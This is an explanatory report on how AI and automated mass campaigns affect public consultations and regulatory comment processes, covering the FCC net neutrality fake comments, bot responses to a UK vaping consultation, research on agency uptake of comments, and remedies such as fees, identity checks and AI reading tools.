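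An agent's wrong guesses also persist after the user corrects its notes. The correction affects future discussions, but the opinions the agent has already given stay the same until the user revises each one, so the user has more to correct when the agent has done more.

### Do agents agree too easily?

If agents are more alike than the people they represent, they may reach agreements that those people wouldn't. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested this with 100 recorded human discussions of a logic puzzle. Participants saw four cards and chose which to turn over to test a rule about the letters and numbers on them. Shao created an agent for each participant, gave it that person's initial answer and had the agents discuss the puzzle.

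In the raw data, all members ended with the same answer in 24 per cent of human groups and 86 per cent of agent groups using the model's chat mode. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because about a fifth of the people never posted a message, and one silent person with an old answer is enough to prevent consensus. In the 45 groups where everyone had posted, the figures were 51 per cent for people and 85 per cent for agents, a gap of 34 points. A separate comparison, based on the answers people actually submitted, gave the same gap. With the model's reasoning mode, the gap was 44 points in both comparisons.

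Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. In chat mode, 54 per cent of all groups agreed on the right answer and 32 per cent on a wrong one. The reasoning mode did much better on the original puzzle, with 84 per cent agreeing on the right answer. But when Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 99 per cent of its groups still agreed, and 74 per cent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

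The two modes seem to reach agreement differently. When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another, consensus in chat mode fell from 87 to 31 per cent, so most of it depended on the discussion. In reasoning mode, 91 per cent of groups agreed even with the messages hidden. Those agents had started with different people's answers but mostly abandoned them for the model's own solution. Something similar seems to have happened on Habermolt.

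Agents can converge on a logic puzzle because it has a right answer, but most political questions don't have one. Shao also had agents replay five classroom discussions about the ethics of using AI in hiring. This time the agents stuck to their assigned opinions more than the students had. Only 20 students took part, so the result is weak evidence, but it suggests that delegates could also miss agreements their owners would have reached in person.

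## What have mass comments done to regulators' decisions?

Regulators' decisions are binding, unlike what the agents on Low and colleagues' website agree on, and many regulators must consult the public before they decide. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency usually publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone and considers them before it issues the final rule. Courts expect the agency to respond to every significant point but not to count supporters and opponents, so repeating an objection adds little to its legal weight.

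In a mass comment campaign, organizers send a public body thousands of similar submissions under many names. The submissions may persuade officials who read them, but their number can also matter, by making a position look popular or by giving officials a public justification for something they already wanted to do. It is hard to tell whether a campaign changed a decision, because nobody can see what the officials would have decided without it.

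### Millions of comments on net neutrality

In 2017 Ajit Pai, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), proposed repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded in 2021 that 18 million of them were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

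About 8.5 million of the fakes came from a campaign for repeal by Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups. The campaign used lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. These companies were supposed to attract supporters with gift cards and sweepstakes, but almost all of them made up the responses instead, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. They copied names and addresses they already had, and one used details stolen in a data breach and posted online, according to Fortune (2021).

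Another 9.3 million fakes supported net neutrality, under invented names. One 19-year-old college student sent 7.7 million of these with automated software.

None of this involved a modern language model. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, and most of the comments came from templates. Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on its share, according to The Republic's *NY AG*, or about 49 cents per fake comment. Templates were already almost free, so most of that money presumably went to finding names to sign them with. A language model would not have made the campaign much cheaper, although it could have made the comments look less alike.

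The campaign mainly sought a large number of comments. Its internal documents described the aim as giving Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, and it wanted the public to believe the repeal had widespread grassroots support.

In December 2017 the FCC voted 3 to 2, along party lines, to repeal its net neutrality rules. The fake comments probably didn't change the result. Ajit Pai, the FCC's chairman, had proposed the repeal before they arrived, and the two sides had nearly equal numbers of fake comments, with about 0.8 million more against repeal.

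The FCC also seems to have used very few of the comments in explaining its decision. Unusually, it cited individual comments by number, and the political scientist Cassandra Handan-Nader traced about 1,200 links between a comment and a response. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) count 25 million comments in the whole proceeding, or roughly one link for every 20,000 comments. Their software found many more responses that named no particular comment. Still, millions of apparent supporters may have made the repeal easier for Pai to defend, even if they changed nobody's vote.

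Three of the lead generators later agreed to pay $4.4 million and change how they run such campaigns. The attorney general criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's involvement.

### Ticked boxes on disposable vapes

The UK's Department of Health and Social Care consulted the public on smoking and youth vaping from October to December 2023. The form had 71 questions and 27 boxes for answers of up to 300 words each, according to *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*. The department received 118,756 responses. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that officials classed 90,835 of these as the work of bots and analysed only the remaining 27,921.

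As evidence, officials said that the flagged responses contained data that didn't fit the route a person takes through the form when filling it in by hand, and that many were duplicates that arrived in quick succession from a small number of internet addresses.

In October 2026 Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published an analysis of the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control*, using data they obtained through a freedom of information request. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) summarises their findings. None of the flagged responses contained free text. All but two answered only three questions, and more than 99.9 per cent of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. They also reported hearing about the consultation on social media.

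If the department had counted every response, the bots would have reversed the apparent balance of opinion. Among valid responses, 79.6 per cent supported restrictions and 18 per cent opposed them, but among all responses, 81.3 per cent were opposed. Assuming that every valid respondent answered the question, about 17,000 fake opponents would have been enough for a tie, and the bots supplied more than five times that number.

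Some of the press attributed the responses to AI. Bowthorpe (2026) told doctors in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* that artificial intelligence had created them, and the Guardian also called them AI bots. The announcement from Gilmore's university, the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), refers only to bots and automation, and the study doesn't identify the technology. The evidence therefore shows only that the responses were automated. A few lines of ordinary code can tick the same boxes thousands of times. A language model would have been useful mainly for the text boxes, which the bots left empty, so the responses added to one side's head count without giving reasons.

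Even the claim that the responses were fraudulent rests largely on the department's word. Maani and Gilmore couldn't check the department's classification because it refused to release the technical data behind it. The pattern is very hard to explain if 90,000 people filled in the form separately. But a campaign website that submitted real visitors' answers through its own servers might leave some of the same traces, and the published data can't rule that out.

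No one knows who was responsible, either. Maani and Gilmore think the pattern suggests a coordinated campaign and is consistent with the tobacco industry's past conduct. They point to an earlier consultation on plain cigarette packaging, in which campaigns supplied 665,989 of 668,433 responses. But they accept that their evidence can't identify a source or sponsor. One small reason for doubt is that 64 per cent of respondents to the vaping consultation who declared links to the tobacco industry supported restrictions on disposable vapes. However, only 307 respondents declared such links, and a company running a covert campaign would be unlikely to declare its own.

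The ban on selling disposable vapes took effect in June 2025 despite the bots. It came under separate legislation from the Tobacco and Vapes Act, which became law in April 2026.

If the department had missed the bots, ministers might have hesitated. They described the case for action on disposables as "finely balanced", because the products help some adults stop smoking but also appeal to children. An apparent 81 per cent majority against restrictions would have given opponents of the ban a strong talking point.

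On other questions, however, ministers departed from the most common answer. Although 50.4 per cent of respondents thought higher prices would not reduce youth vaping and 42.2 per cent thought they would, the government saw a strong case for making vapes less affordable. For shops that sell tobacco to under-age customers, 44 per cent of respondents wanted a fixed penalty of £200, but the government chose £100, which 17.8 per cent wanted. It also disregarded the views of respondents with declared tobacco links when setting policy, because an international treaty requires it to protect health policy from the tobacco industry.

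More broadly, Maani worries that departments don't know about the campaigns they fail to catch. These bots were easy to notice because they repeated themselves and took impossible routes through the form. A more careful operator could have varied the answers and had a language model fill in the text boxes, so the known cases may be mostly the clumsy ones.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

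The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7 to 5 against proposed rules to reduce pollution from gas furnaces and water heaters. Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules.

Unlike the ticks on the British form, these emails gave reasons. But some of the 20,000 emails repeated the same arguments, and the number alone could impress a board member who hadn't read any of them. Most of the board's members are local politicians, such as mayors and county supervisors, who have more reason than civil servants to wonder how many voters are angry.

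The emails went through a company's campaign platform, so at least their delivery was automated. The company denies using AI in this campaign. Such platforms can insert names into a template or swap in prepared paragraphs without a language model, and the wording of a short email is weak evidence of how it was written.

The district contacted 172 of the people named as senders. Only five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the emails. If those five were typical of all the named senders, about 12,000 emails were false. If the other 169 people contacted did send theirs, the estimate falls to about 350. The first estimate may be much too high, because people whose names had been misused had more reason to reply, and the second may be much too low, because some of those who didn't reply may not have sent the emails either.

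The emails could have decided the outcome, since the rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had changed sides. Anything else that might have moved two members could have done the same, including worries about the cost to households. Nobody has established that the false emails caused the rejection, which would require showing that some members gave weight to the number of messages and would have voted differently on the genuine ones alone. This is still a more plausible case of influence than the FCC's repeal, because the vote was close and the emails all took the same side.

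### What agencies take from ordinary comments

Scandals are not representative of ordinary rulemaking. Spangher and colleagues assembled a much wider record of 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026. The FCC received 30.6 million of the comments, so a few huge campaigns dominate any simple total.

The researchers used language models to split rules into individual requirements and comments into claims. They then matched the claims to the requirements and to the agencies' written responses. To limit the influence of mass campaigns, they grouped near-identical comments and analysed one representative comment from each group.

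Suppose an agency proposes to close the Bloomfield Track from December to April, and Cara comments that the track should instead close "after 50 millimetres of rain". If her phrase appears in the final rule, the researchers count her comment as directly taken up. If the final rule closes the track "after heavy rain", they count the comment as responsive, because the agency has accepted her point in its own words. If the agency keeps its original dates and rejects her suggestion, they count the comment as opposed.

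| Comments matched to | Wording taken up directly | Point taken up in other words |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement that the agency modified | 10.8% | 11.8% |
| A requirement that the agency added | 26% | 32% |

These rates are substantial, and they show that commenting is often more than a formality. But they apply only to comments that the software had already matched to a changed part of a rule. It found about 494,000 links between 13.6 million claims and the final requirements, so at most 4 per cent of claims had a link. A shared phrase also doesn't prove influence, because the agency might already have been planning the change, or have taken the phrase from a meeting with the company that submitted the comment. Human reviewers confirmed the model's judgement about direct uptake in 80 per cent of 70 test cases, so the rates also contain some classification error.

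Of the comments they answered, agencies disagreed with 35 per cent, agreed with 25 per cent and partly agreed with 11 per cent. They gave the rest a neutral or unclear reply.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 854 federal rules by a researcher named Love. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies discuss comments partly to build a record that judges will accept if the rule is challenged, while keeping control of the policy. If so, a well-argued comment can create a lot of work for an agency without changing the rule.

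### Does it help to have more people on your side?

Mass campaigns seem to have little effect on the text of rules. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research that found hardly any measurable influence, and they excluded mass comments from their own study for that reason. They also cite a survey in which 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

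By contrast, Tran and colleagues report that the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors found that agencies responded to the number of comments as well as their content, and that businesses had disproportionate influence. The two sets of findings may be compatible. Twenty companies that separately object to a deadline give an agency some evidence that the deadline is impractical, while 20,000 copies of one letter mostly show that someone organized a campaign.

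Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, analysed 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rulemakings to see which parts of a rule attract comments. They followed individual obligations, such as an emissions limit or a reporting deadline, from the proposed rule to the final one. The EPA revised 69.0 per cent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5 per cent of the others.

This pattern could arise even if the volume of comments had no effect, if controversial rules attract many comments and undergo many revisions for other reasons. Suppose the EPA revises 80 per cent of the obligations in a controversial rule and 40 per cent of those in a quiet one, regardless of what anyone writes. If most comments concern the controversial rule, obligations that draw many comments will change more often than those that draw few.

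Fan and Yao therefore compared obligations within the same rule. The odds of revision were 54 per cent higher for the much-discussed ones, but the margin of error ran from 17 per cent lower to 187 per cent higher, so comments may have a sizeable effect or none. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned, so the EPA had other reasons for changing its proposals.

Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation made no clear difference either. The EPA revised 68.3 per cent of obligations with at least one supporter and 62.3 per cent of those with at least one opponent. If it had been counting votes, it should have revised the opposed obligations more often. The comparison is rough because some obligations had both supporters and opponents. The busiest proceedings also contained many form letters and attachments that the researchers couldn't analyse, so their result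 applies more to written arguments than to campaigns with hundreds of thousands of signatures.

Agencies may respond less to mass comments, judging by figures from Spangher and colleagues. They linked about 18 per cent of all comments to a response, but between 27 and 87 per cent of the groups of similar comments, depending on the agency. One would expect this difference if the largest groups were the least likely to get a response. Part of the difference may be technical, since about 29 per cent of comments were missing or unreadable by the time the software analysed them.

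Large organisations may have an advantage that does not depend on numbers. When organisations made up most of the commenters on a much-discussed obligation, the EPA's revisions more often changed the wording than the substance. Fan and Yao caution that they had to guess from each comment's title whether an organisation had sent it, and the pattern was inconclusive within individual rules. They think the main inequality arises earlier, because some people are better able to find the important obligations in a 200-page proposal and understand them well enough to object.

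Information capture is when companies bury regulators in technical material to gain influence. Tran and colleagues found little sign of it in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The result might not hold for older industries with decades of internal data, and citations are only one way to give an agency information.

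### Comments written by language models

Spangher and colleagues tested how well models could stand in for the public by giving them proposed rules and asking how the rules should change. Only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' feedback matched points in real comments. The models criticised the proposals broadly, but gave fewer specifics and citations than people did and lacked people's personal experience.

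Most of the models also produced output that was closest to comments from government bodies and industry and furthest from those of labour unions. It overlapped with up to 68 per cent of the government bodies' claims, but with as little as 26 per cent of the unions'. Asking a model to adopt the perspective of a particular kind of commenter did not remove the skew. An agency that used a model to predict public reactions could therefore underestimate workers' objections. If thousands of people asked a model what to say about a rule, their comments might share the same bias even without an organised campaign.

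A model's comments may match human comments poorly because the model raised good points that people missed. The test also let the models choose what to say, whereas a campaign tells them which side to take and may supply its own evidence. A factory owner who gives a model two years of emissions data will get a more specific comment than someone who pastes in the proposal and asks for thoughts.

A model can also help people without lawyers. It can find the paragraph of a proposed rule that affects a bus driver's shifts, explain it and help turn the driver's experience into a comment the agency can use. This could reduce the inequality that Fan and Yao describe, but only if the driver supplies the experience. Without it, the model is likely to produce general criticism that is hard to turn into a change to the rule.

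Many such comments would also burden an agency differently from the earlier campaigns. The British bots raised no point that anyone had to answer, and an agency can answer a thousand copies of a template with a single response. But if a thousand machine-written comments each raised a different significant objection, the agency might have to address them all, even if it left the rule unchanged.

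## Can public bodies read and check a flood of submissions?

Officials with too much to read have long given more weight to a long, specific letter than to a signed postcard, because few people would spend an evening writing unless they cared about the subject and knew something about it. Language models have made length and detail weaker evidence of that care and knowledge, so public bodies now need other ways to decide what to read and whom to believe.

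### What a long letter used to show

In signalling theory, a message is more credible when sending it takes more time, money or discomfort. Suppose 50 people who live near the Bloomfield Track care enough to spend an evening writing to the council, and another 350 would spend five minutes. If a decent letter takes an evening to write, the council gets 50 letters, all from people who care a great deal. If people can produce one in five minutes with a language model, the council gets 400. It now learns that 400 people care at least a little, but it can't tell which 50 care a great deal.

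Even a small effort can be informative. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) studied written applications on an online job platform. Before language models, effort helped predict how strong a signal an application gave employers, even though more than three quarters of applications took under two minutes. Among later applications written with the platform's AI tool, those that took more effort tended to give a weaker signal. Effort also became less predictive among people who didn't use the tool, perhaps because some of them used a different AI tool.

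Readers may be slow to adjust to the wide use of AI. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages.

Length is a similar shortcut. Tran and colleagues excluded comments shorter than two pages from their study of comments on AI policy, because earlier research suggested that such comments rarely contain much substance. The rule removed 10,452 comments, about 80 per cent of them from individuals. It may have worked well enough for older comments, but a model can now expand one paragraph to three pages.

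### Can readers spot a machine?

The first tests came before ChatGPT. In October 2019, for *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss used the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, to write comments on Idaho's request to change its Medicaid programme (public health insurance for people on low incomes). Over four days, a bot submitted 1,001 of them to the federal website, where they made up 55 per cent of all the comments received. Weiss then withdrew them. Many were relevant, and some described invented personal experiences. Weiss also trained 108 online workers to recognise machine-written comments and showed them some of the bot's. The workers classified 49.6 per cent correctly, about as well as if they had guessed.

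A year later, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether politicians would answer such messages. As they explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, they sent 32,398 emails on six issues to about 7,200 US state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the rest. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails only two percentage points less often than the students' emails. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health policy, but on policing, taxes and reproductive rights they were up to four points lower for the GPT-3 emails.

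A reply doesn't prove that anyone was convinced, since an office may answer most of its mail with a standard letter. Some legislators noticed mistakes, such as "Rebecca Johnson" being "a single father" in one email. Current models rarely make errors like that, so these experiments probably understate how hard machine-written letters are to recognise today.

Software can help identify machine-written submissions, but it needs to be very accurate. Kreps and Kriner cited detectors that were right nearly 90 per cent of the time. Suppose a council receives 1,000 letters, 100 of them written by machine, and its detector correctly classifies 90 per cent of each kind. It will flag 90 machine-written letters and 90 of the 900 human ones, so half the people under suspicion will have written their own letters.

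A council needs to know whether a letter comes from a real person and whether its claims are true, and even a perfect AI detector would establish neither. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) estimates that by 2026 more than 15 per cent of motions in the UK parliament and 9 per cent in Sweden's contained at least one AI-generated paragraph. If members of parliament use AI to draft sincere motions, residents can do the same with objections. A detector would flag both a pensioner who had a chatbot tidy up her letter and a company that sent AI-written letters from 500 invented pensioners. Sanchez (2026), in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, likewise argues that not all AI comments are the same.

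### Eighty-four suspected floods

Schmitz and colleagues looked for evidence that AI was already straining governments. They define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI and substantially strains a service. In each of 12 countries, they searched 13 areas of government, from taxes to public consultations. Language models proposed 2,288 services and gathered evidence about them online, and a human reviewer made the final decisions.

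The dataset includes a case only if AI could plausibly have made submitting easier, there was evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and an official or reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. Fewer than one in twenty candidates met all three criteria, leaving 84 cases in 11 countries. In 58 of these, officials attributed the change to AI.

These cases can't show that AI caused the surges. An official who blames AI may be right, but demand also rises when policies change or the economy weakens. Only 25 cases have figures for requests over time, and in some of those, requests were already rising before ChatGPT appeared. The researchers also looked only for positive cases, so they can't say what share of services have a problem.

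In 87 per cent of cases, a language model wrote text and a person did the rest by hand. Requests became more complex in 90 per cent of cases, more numerous in 60 per cent, and both in half. In German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. The pattern may partly reflect what officials notice. A forty-page letter in the style of a lawyer is easy to blame on AI, while a form filled in by software can look like any other.

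### Consultations in Germany, England and Japan

Most of the cases concern services and courts, but some concern public consultations like those that might decide what happens to the Track. Schmitz and colleagues pick out examples from Germany, England and Japan, where submissions became more numerous and more complex.

In Germany, where the public can comment on the likely environmental effects of large projects, authorities responded to the surge by dismissing submissions in batches. Japanese authorities did the same during consultations on the national energy plan, and also blocked submissions from particular internet addresses. In England, the surge affected local plans, in which councils decide where building may take place. The response included AI tools that analyse the sentiment of large numbers of comments.

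Schmitz and colleagues say that batch dismissal appears effective, though they didn't measure the success of any response. It saves work, but it may be unfair if one of the similar letters contains a new fact. Blocking an address is also crude, because an office or a university may share one, and a determined sender can switch to another. Weiss's equipment in 2019 already included a proxy server, which can disguise where messages come from.

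Sentiment analysis can estimate how many residents are angry about a proposed housing site, but it leaves out evidence a planner also needs, such as one resident's photographs of the site flooded.

### Fewer letters or shorter ones?

A remedy that reduces the number of submissions may not shorten them. Suppose a council usually gets 1,000 responses of 500 words. At 250 words a minute, one official would need about 33 hours to read them. If AI raises the number by half and triples the length, the reading would take 150 hours. A fee that brings the number back to 1,000 would still leave 100 hours of reading, while a 500-word limit with no fee would leave 50.

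| Remedy | Effect on number | Effect on length | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Reduces it | None | Deters people with little money |
| Identity check | Removes invented people | None | Excludes some real people and ends anonymity |
| Limit per person | Reduces it, if identities are real | None | Easy to evade without identity checks |
| Word limit | None | Reduces it | Cuts out detailed evidence |
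| Grouping similar submissions | Reduces the reading | Reduces repetition | Can hide an unusual point |
| AI reading tool | Handles more | Handles more | Makes mistakes that are hard to see |

Governments can introduce a fee quickly wherever they have a way to collect payments. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, which people use to get documents from public bodies. Even a small fee would make mass campaigns much more expensive. A dollar per comment would have tripled what the broadband industry paid for fake comments on net neutrality. But a fee on consultation responses would charge people for giving their views, and it would be a trivial expense for a property developer.

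Identity checks target invented people more directly, and they make it possible to enforce limits per person. Schmitz and colleagues recommend adding digital identity to the most exposed services. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of it, but its quality varies widely. An agency that required proof of identity would also lose comments from people who can speak only anonymously, such as an employee who knows that a factory is breaking the rules. US agencies can currently accept anonymous comments. Weiss suggested a lighter check, the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, but Schmitz and colleagues note that these no longer reliably distinguish people from machines.

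Public bodies can also ask for shorter submissions. The ICO's *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence*, guidance from the UK's information regulator, gives authorities wording they can use on their websites to warn people that AI can make requests needlessly complex and to ask them to check that the final text reflects what they want to know. Stockport Council's *Using AI to contact the council* uses much of this wording and adds that short requests usually get quicker and more accurate answers. Publishing this advice costs almost nothing and excludes nobody, but it won't stop people who deliberately cause trouble.

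In the flooding dataset, governments had introduced AI tools in 21 cases, redesigned part of a service in 13, and added fees, limits or other friction in 14. The redesigns were all small, because larger ones can take years and may need new laws. Schmitz and colleagues therefore expect many governments to fall back on friction when submissions surge.

mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) argues that governments have long rationed planning objections and consultation responses by making them tedious. The British charity worries that officials will recreate those barriers without thinking about whom they exclude, and would rather find collective solutions that serve many people at once. If a hundred residents want the same report on the Track, for example, the council could publish it instead of answering a hundred requests.

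### Grouping letters that share no words

Agencies already use software to group form letters. One standard method, MinHash, estimates how much the wording of two texts overlaps, so it catches copies with a few changes. It misses letters that make the same point with hardly a word in common, such as "close the road because it washes mud into the sea" and "sediment from the Track is reaching the reef, so shut it". Spangher and colleagues found that campaigns increasingly reword their letters in ways that defeat MinHash, and they consider reliably detecting AI rewrites an unsolved problem.

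Grouping submissions by argument may work better. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and by language models on 195 debate topics from the *New York Times*. Within a debate, 65.3 per cent of the people's main arguments appeared only once, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. About 77 per cent of the models' main arguments overlapped substantially with one that a person had made. A thousand AI-written letters about the Track might therefore contain only a dozen distinct arguments, even if no two letters share a sentence.

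The models in that comparison were not instructed to be original, but a campaign that wants to exhaust an agency can ask a model for 500 different objections and send one in each letter. Grouping the letters also doesn't reveal how many people are behind them.

### The duty to consider every point

US agencies may disregard comments that are plainly fake, irrelevant or duplicated, but they must consider the rest. Weiss notes that courts had already blocked Medicaid changes in three states because officials failed to consider comments showing that the changes worked against the programme's purpose. UK public bodies have similar duties to consider complaints and information requests properly and respond meaningfully, according to an article on generative AI in Local Government Lawyer.

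An agency can answer 999 letters about mud with a single reply, but if the thousandth says that a culvert is about to collapse, the agency has to find that letter. An official who reads a random 50 of the 1,000 has a 95 per cent chance of missing it.

Reading every submission by hand can take a very long time. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a recent change to the US limit on fine particles in the air. The agency took three years to change one number, processed 700,000 comments and published 200 pages of explanation. At three minutes each, the comments would take 35,000 hours to read, or roughly 20 years of one person's working time, though many were presumably copies.

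Caputo proposes that agencies use AI to process comments, while courts, legislators and the public use it to check the agencies' reasoning. An agency would keep a file on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests and versions. If an update changed the system enough to alter how a rule works, the agency would have to go through a formal process again. Judges would defer to an agency that had audited its system against set standards. One audit could cover many decisions, so the work of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of comments.

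That would work well for ordinary comments, but it could fail the person who wrote about the culvert. If the software overlooked that letter and its writer went to court, the court would be inclined to trust the software because it had passed a general test. An audit would need to measure how often the software misses a point that only one person makes, because a high average accuracy can hide those misses.

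### Whose comments do the tools miss?

The UK government's Consult tool sorts written responses into themes, which officials then check. It was first used live in 2025, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers that drew more than 2,000 responses. The government said the results were nearly identical to those of officials.

Such a comparison can show high accuracy even if the tool misses half of a minority's comments. Suppose 20 of 2,000 people raise the same safety problem and the tool files ten of their responses under the wrong theme. If it sorts all the other responses correctly, it is 99.5 per cent accurate, but the report to ministers counts only ten of the 20 people who raised the problem.

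*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that AI summaries tend to serve people with minority opinions less well. On the topic of tariffs, the researchers attribute this to how few minority opinions there were, which made them easier to overlook. A consultation can have the same problem, since the most useful comment may come from the only person who knows about a particular culvert.

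Matching texts to one another is also error-prone. Spangher and colleagues used a second round of AI review to check how their software had paired proposed requirements with final ones, and changed the label on about 20 per cent of pairs. Officials could similarly catch some mistakes by running a second model and reading the comments where the two models' results differ, but this would not reveal mistakes that both models made.

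### Is the strain only moderate?

Schmitz and colleagues judge the effects so far to be moderate. They found overworked staff and requests for bigger budgets, but less strain than mass comment campaigns have caused, and they think acute collapse is unlikely. News coverage was more dramatic. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* reported a warning that authorities would soon run out of capacity unless they acted quickly.

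British public bodies sounded more worried in November 2026. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’* described a sharp rise in the number and length of complaints, with no extra money to handle them. Thomas (2026) reported in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* that Newport City Council in Wales faced a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that was "only growing".

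*Generative complaints* obtained three years of monthly totals from a dozen British bodies that investigate complaints and found a broad rise in complaints. But none of those bodies seems to have formally analysed AI's role in the rise, and complaints can also increase for other reasons, such as banks behaving badly. The MJ, a magazine for council managers, quotes the information regulator as saying that AI "may explain" the increase in information requests in 2025.

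These reports mostly concern complaints and requests, which an official usually has to answer one at a time. The worst cases in the flooding dataset also require individual answers. They include court claims and objections to property tax valuations, where each submission can bring its sender money or oblige someone to act. An authority running a consultation can answer many people together, so the judgement that the strain is moderate is more convincing for consultations. The strain is moderate partly because officials in Germany and Japan could discard submissions in bulk, which moved some of the burden onto the people who wrote them.

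### People who can now write

Some of the extra submissions come from people who already had something to say but found it hard to write. Before AI could help, a letter showed that its writer cared, but also that they had a free evening and were comfortable with formal language. A neighbour who works nights, or who speaks English as a second language, might have watched the mud run into the sea for years without telling the council. The article in Local Government Lawyer points out that AI can help people who previously struggled to write a formal complaint or request.

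Earlier technology had a similar effect. Schmitz and colleagues cite a Boston app for requesting municipal services that led to 33 per cent more reports. If a service was affordable only because many people gave up, it has a budget problem, and making the service harder to use hides that problem by causing people to give up again. The ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests* (2026) aims to preserve everyone's access to information while keeping the service workable.

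Help with writing may also remove the signs of urgency that officials need. *Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025) predicts that when AI makes a message more polite, civil servants will find it more respectful but less urgent. The neighbour's own angry paragraph about the mud might get a quicker response than a model's polite, page-long version of it.
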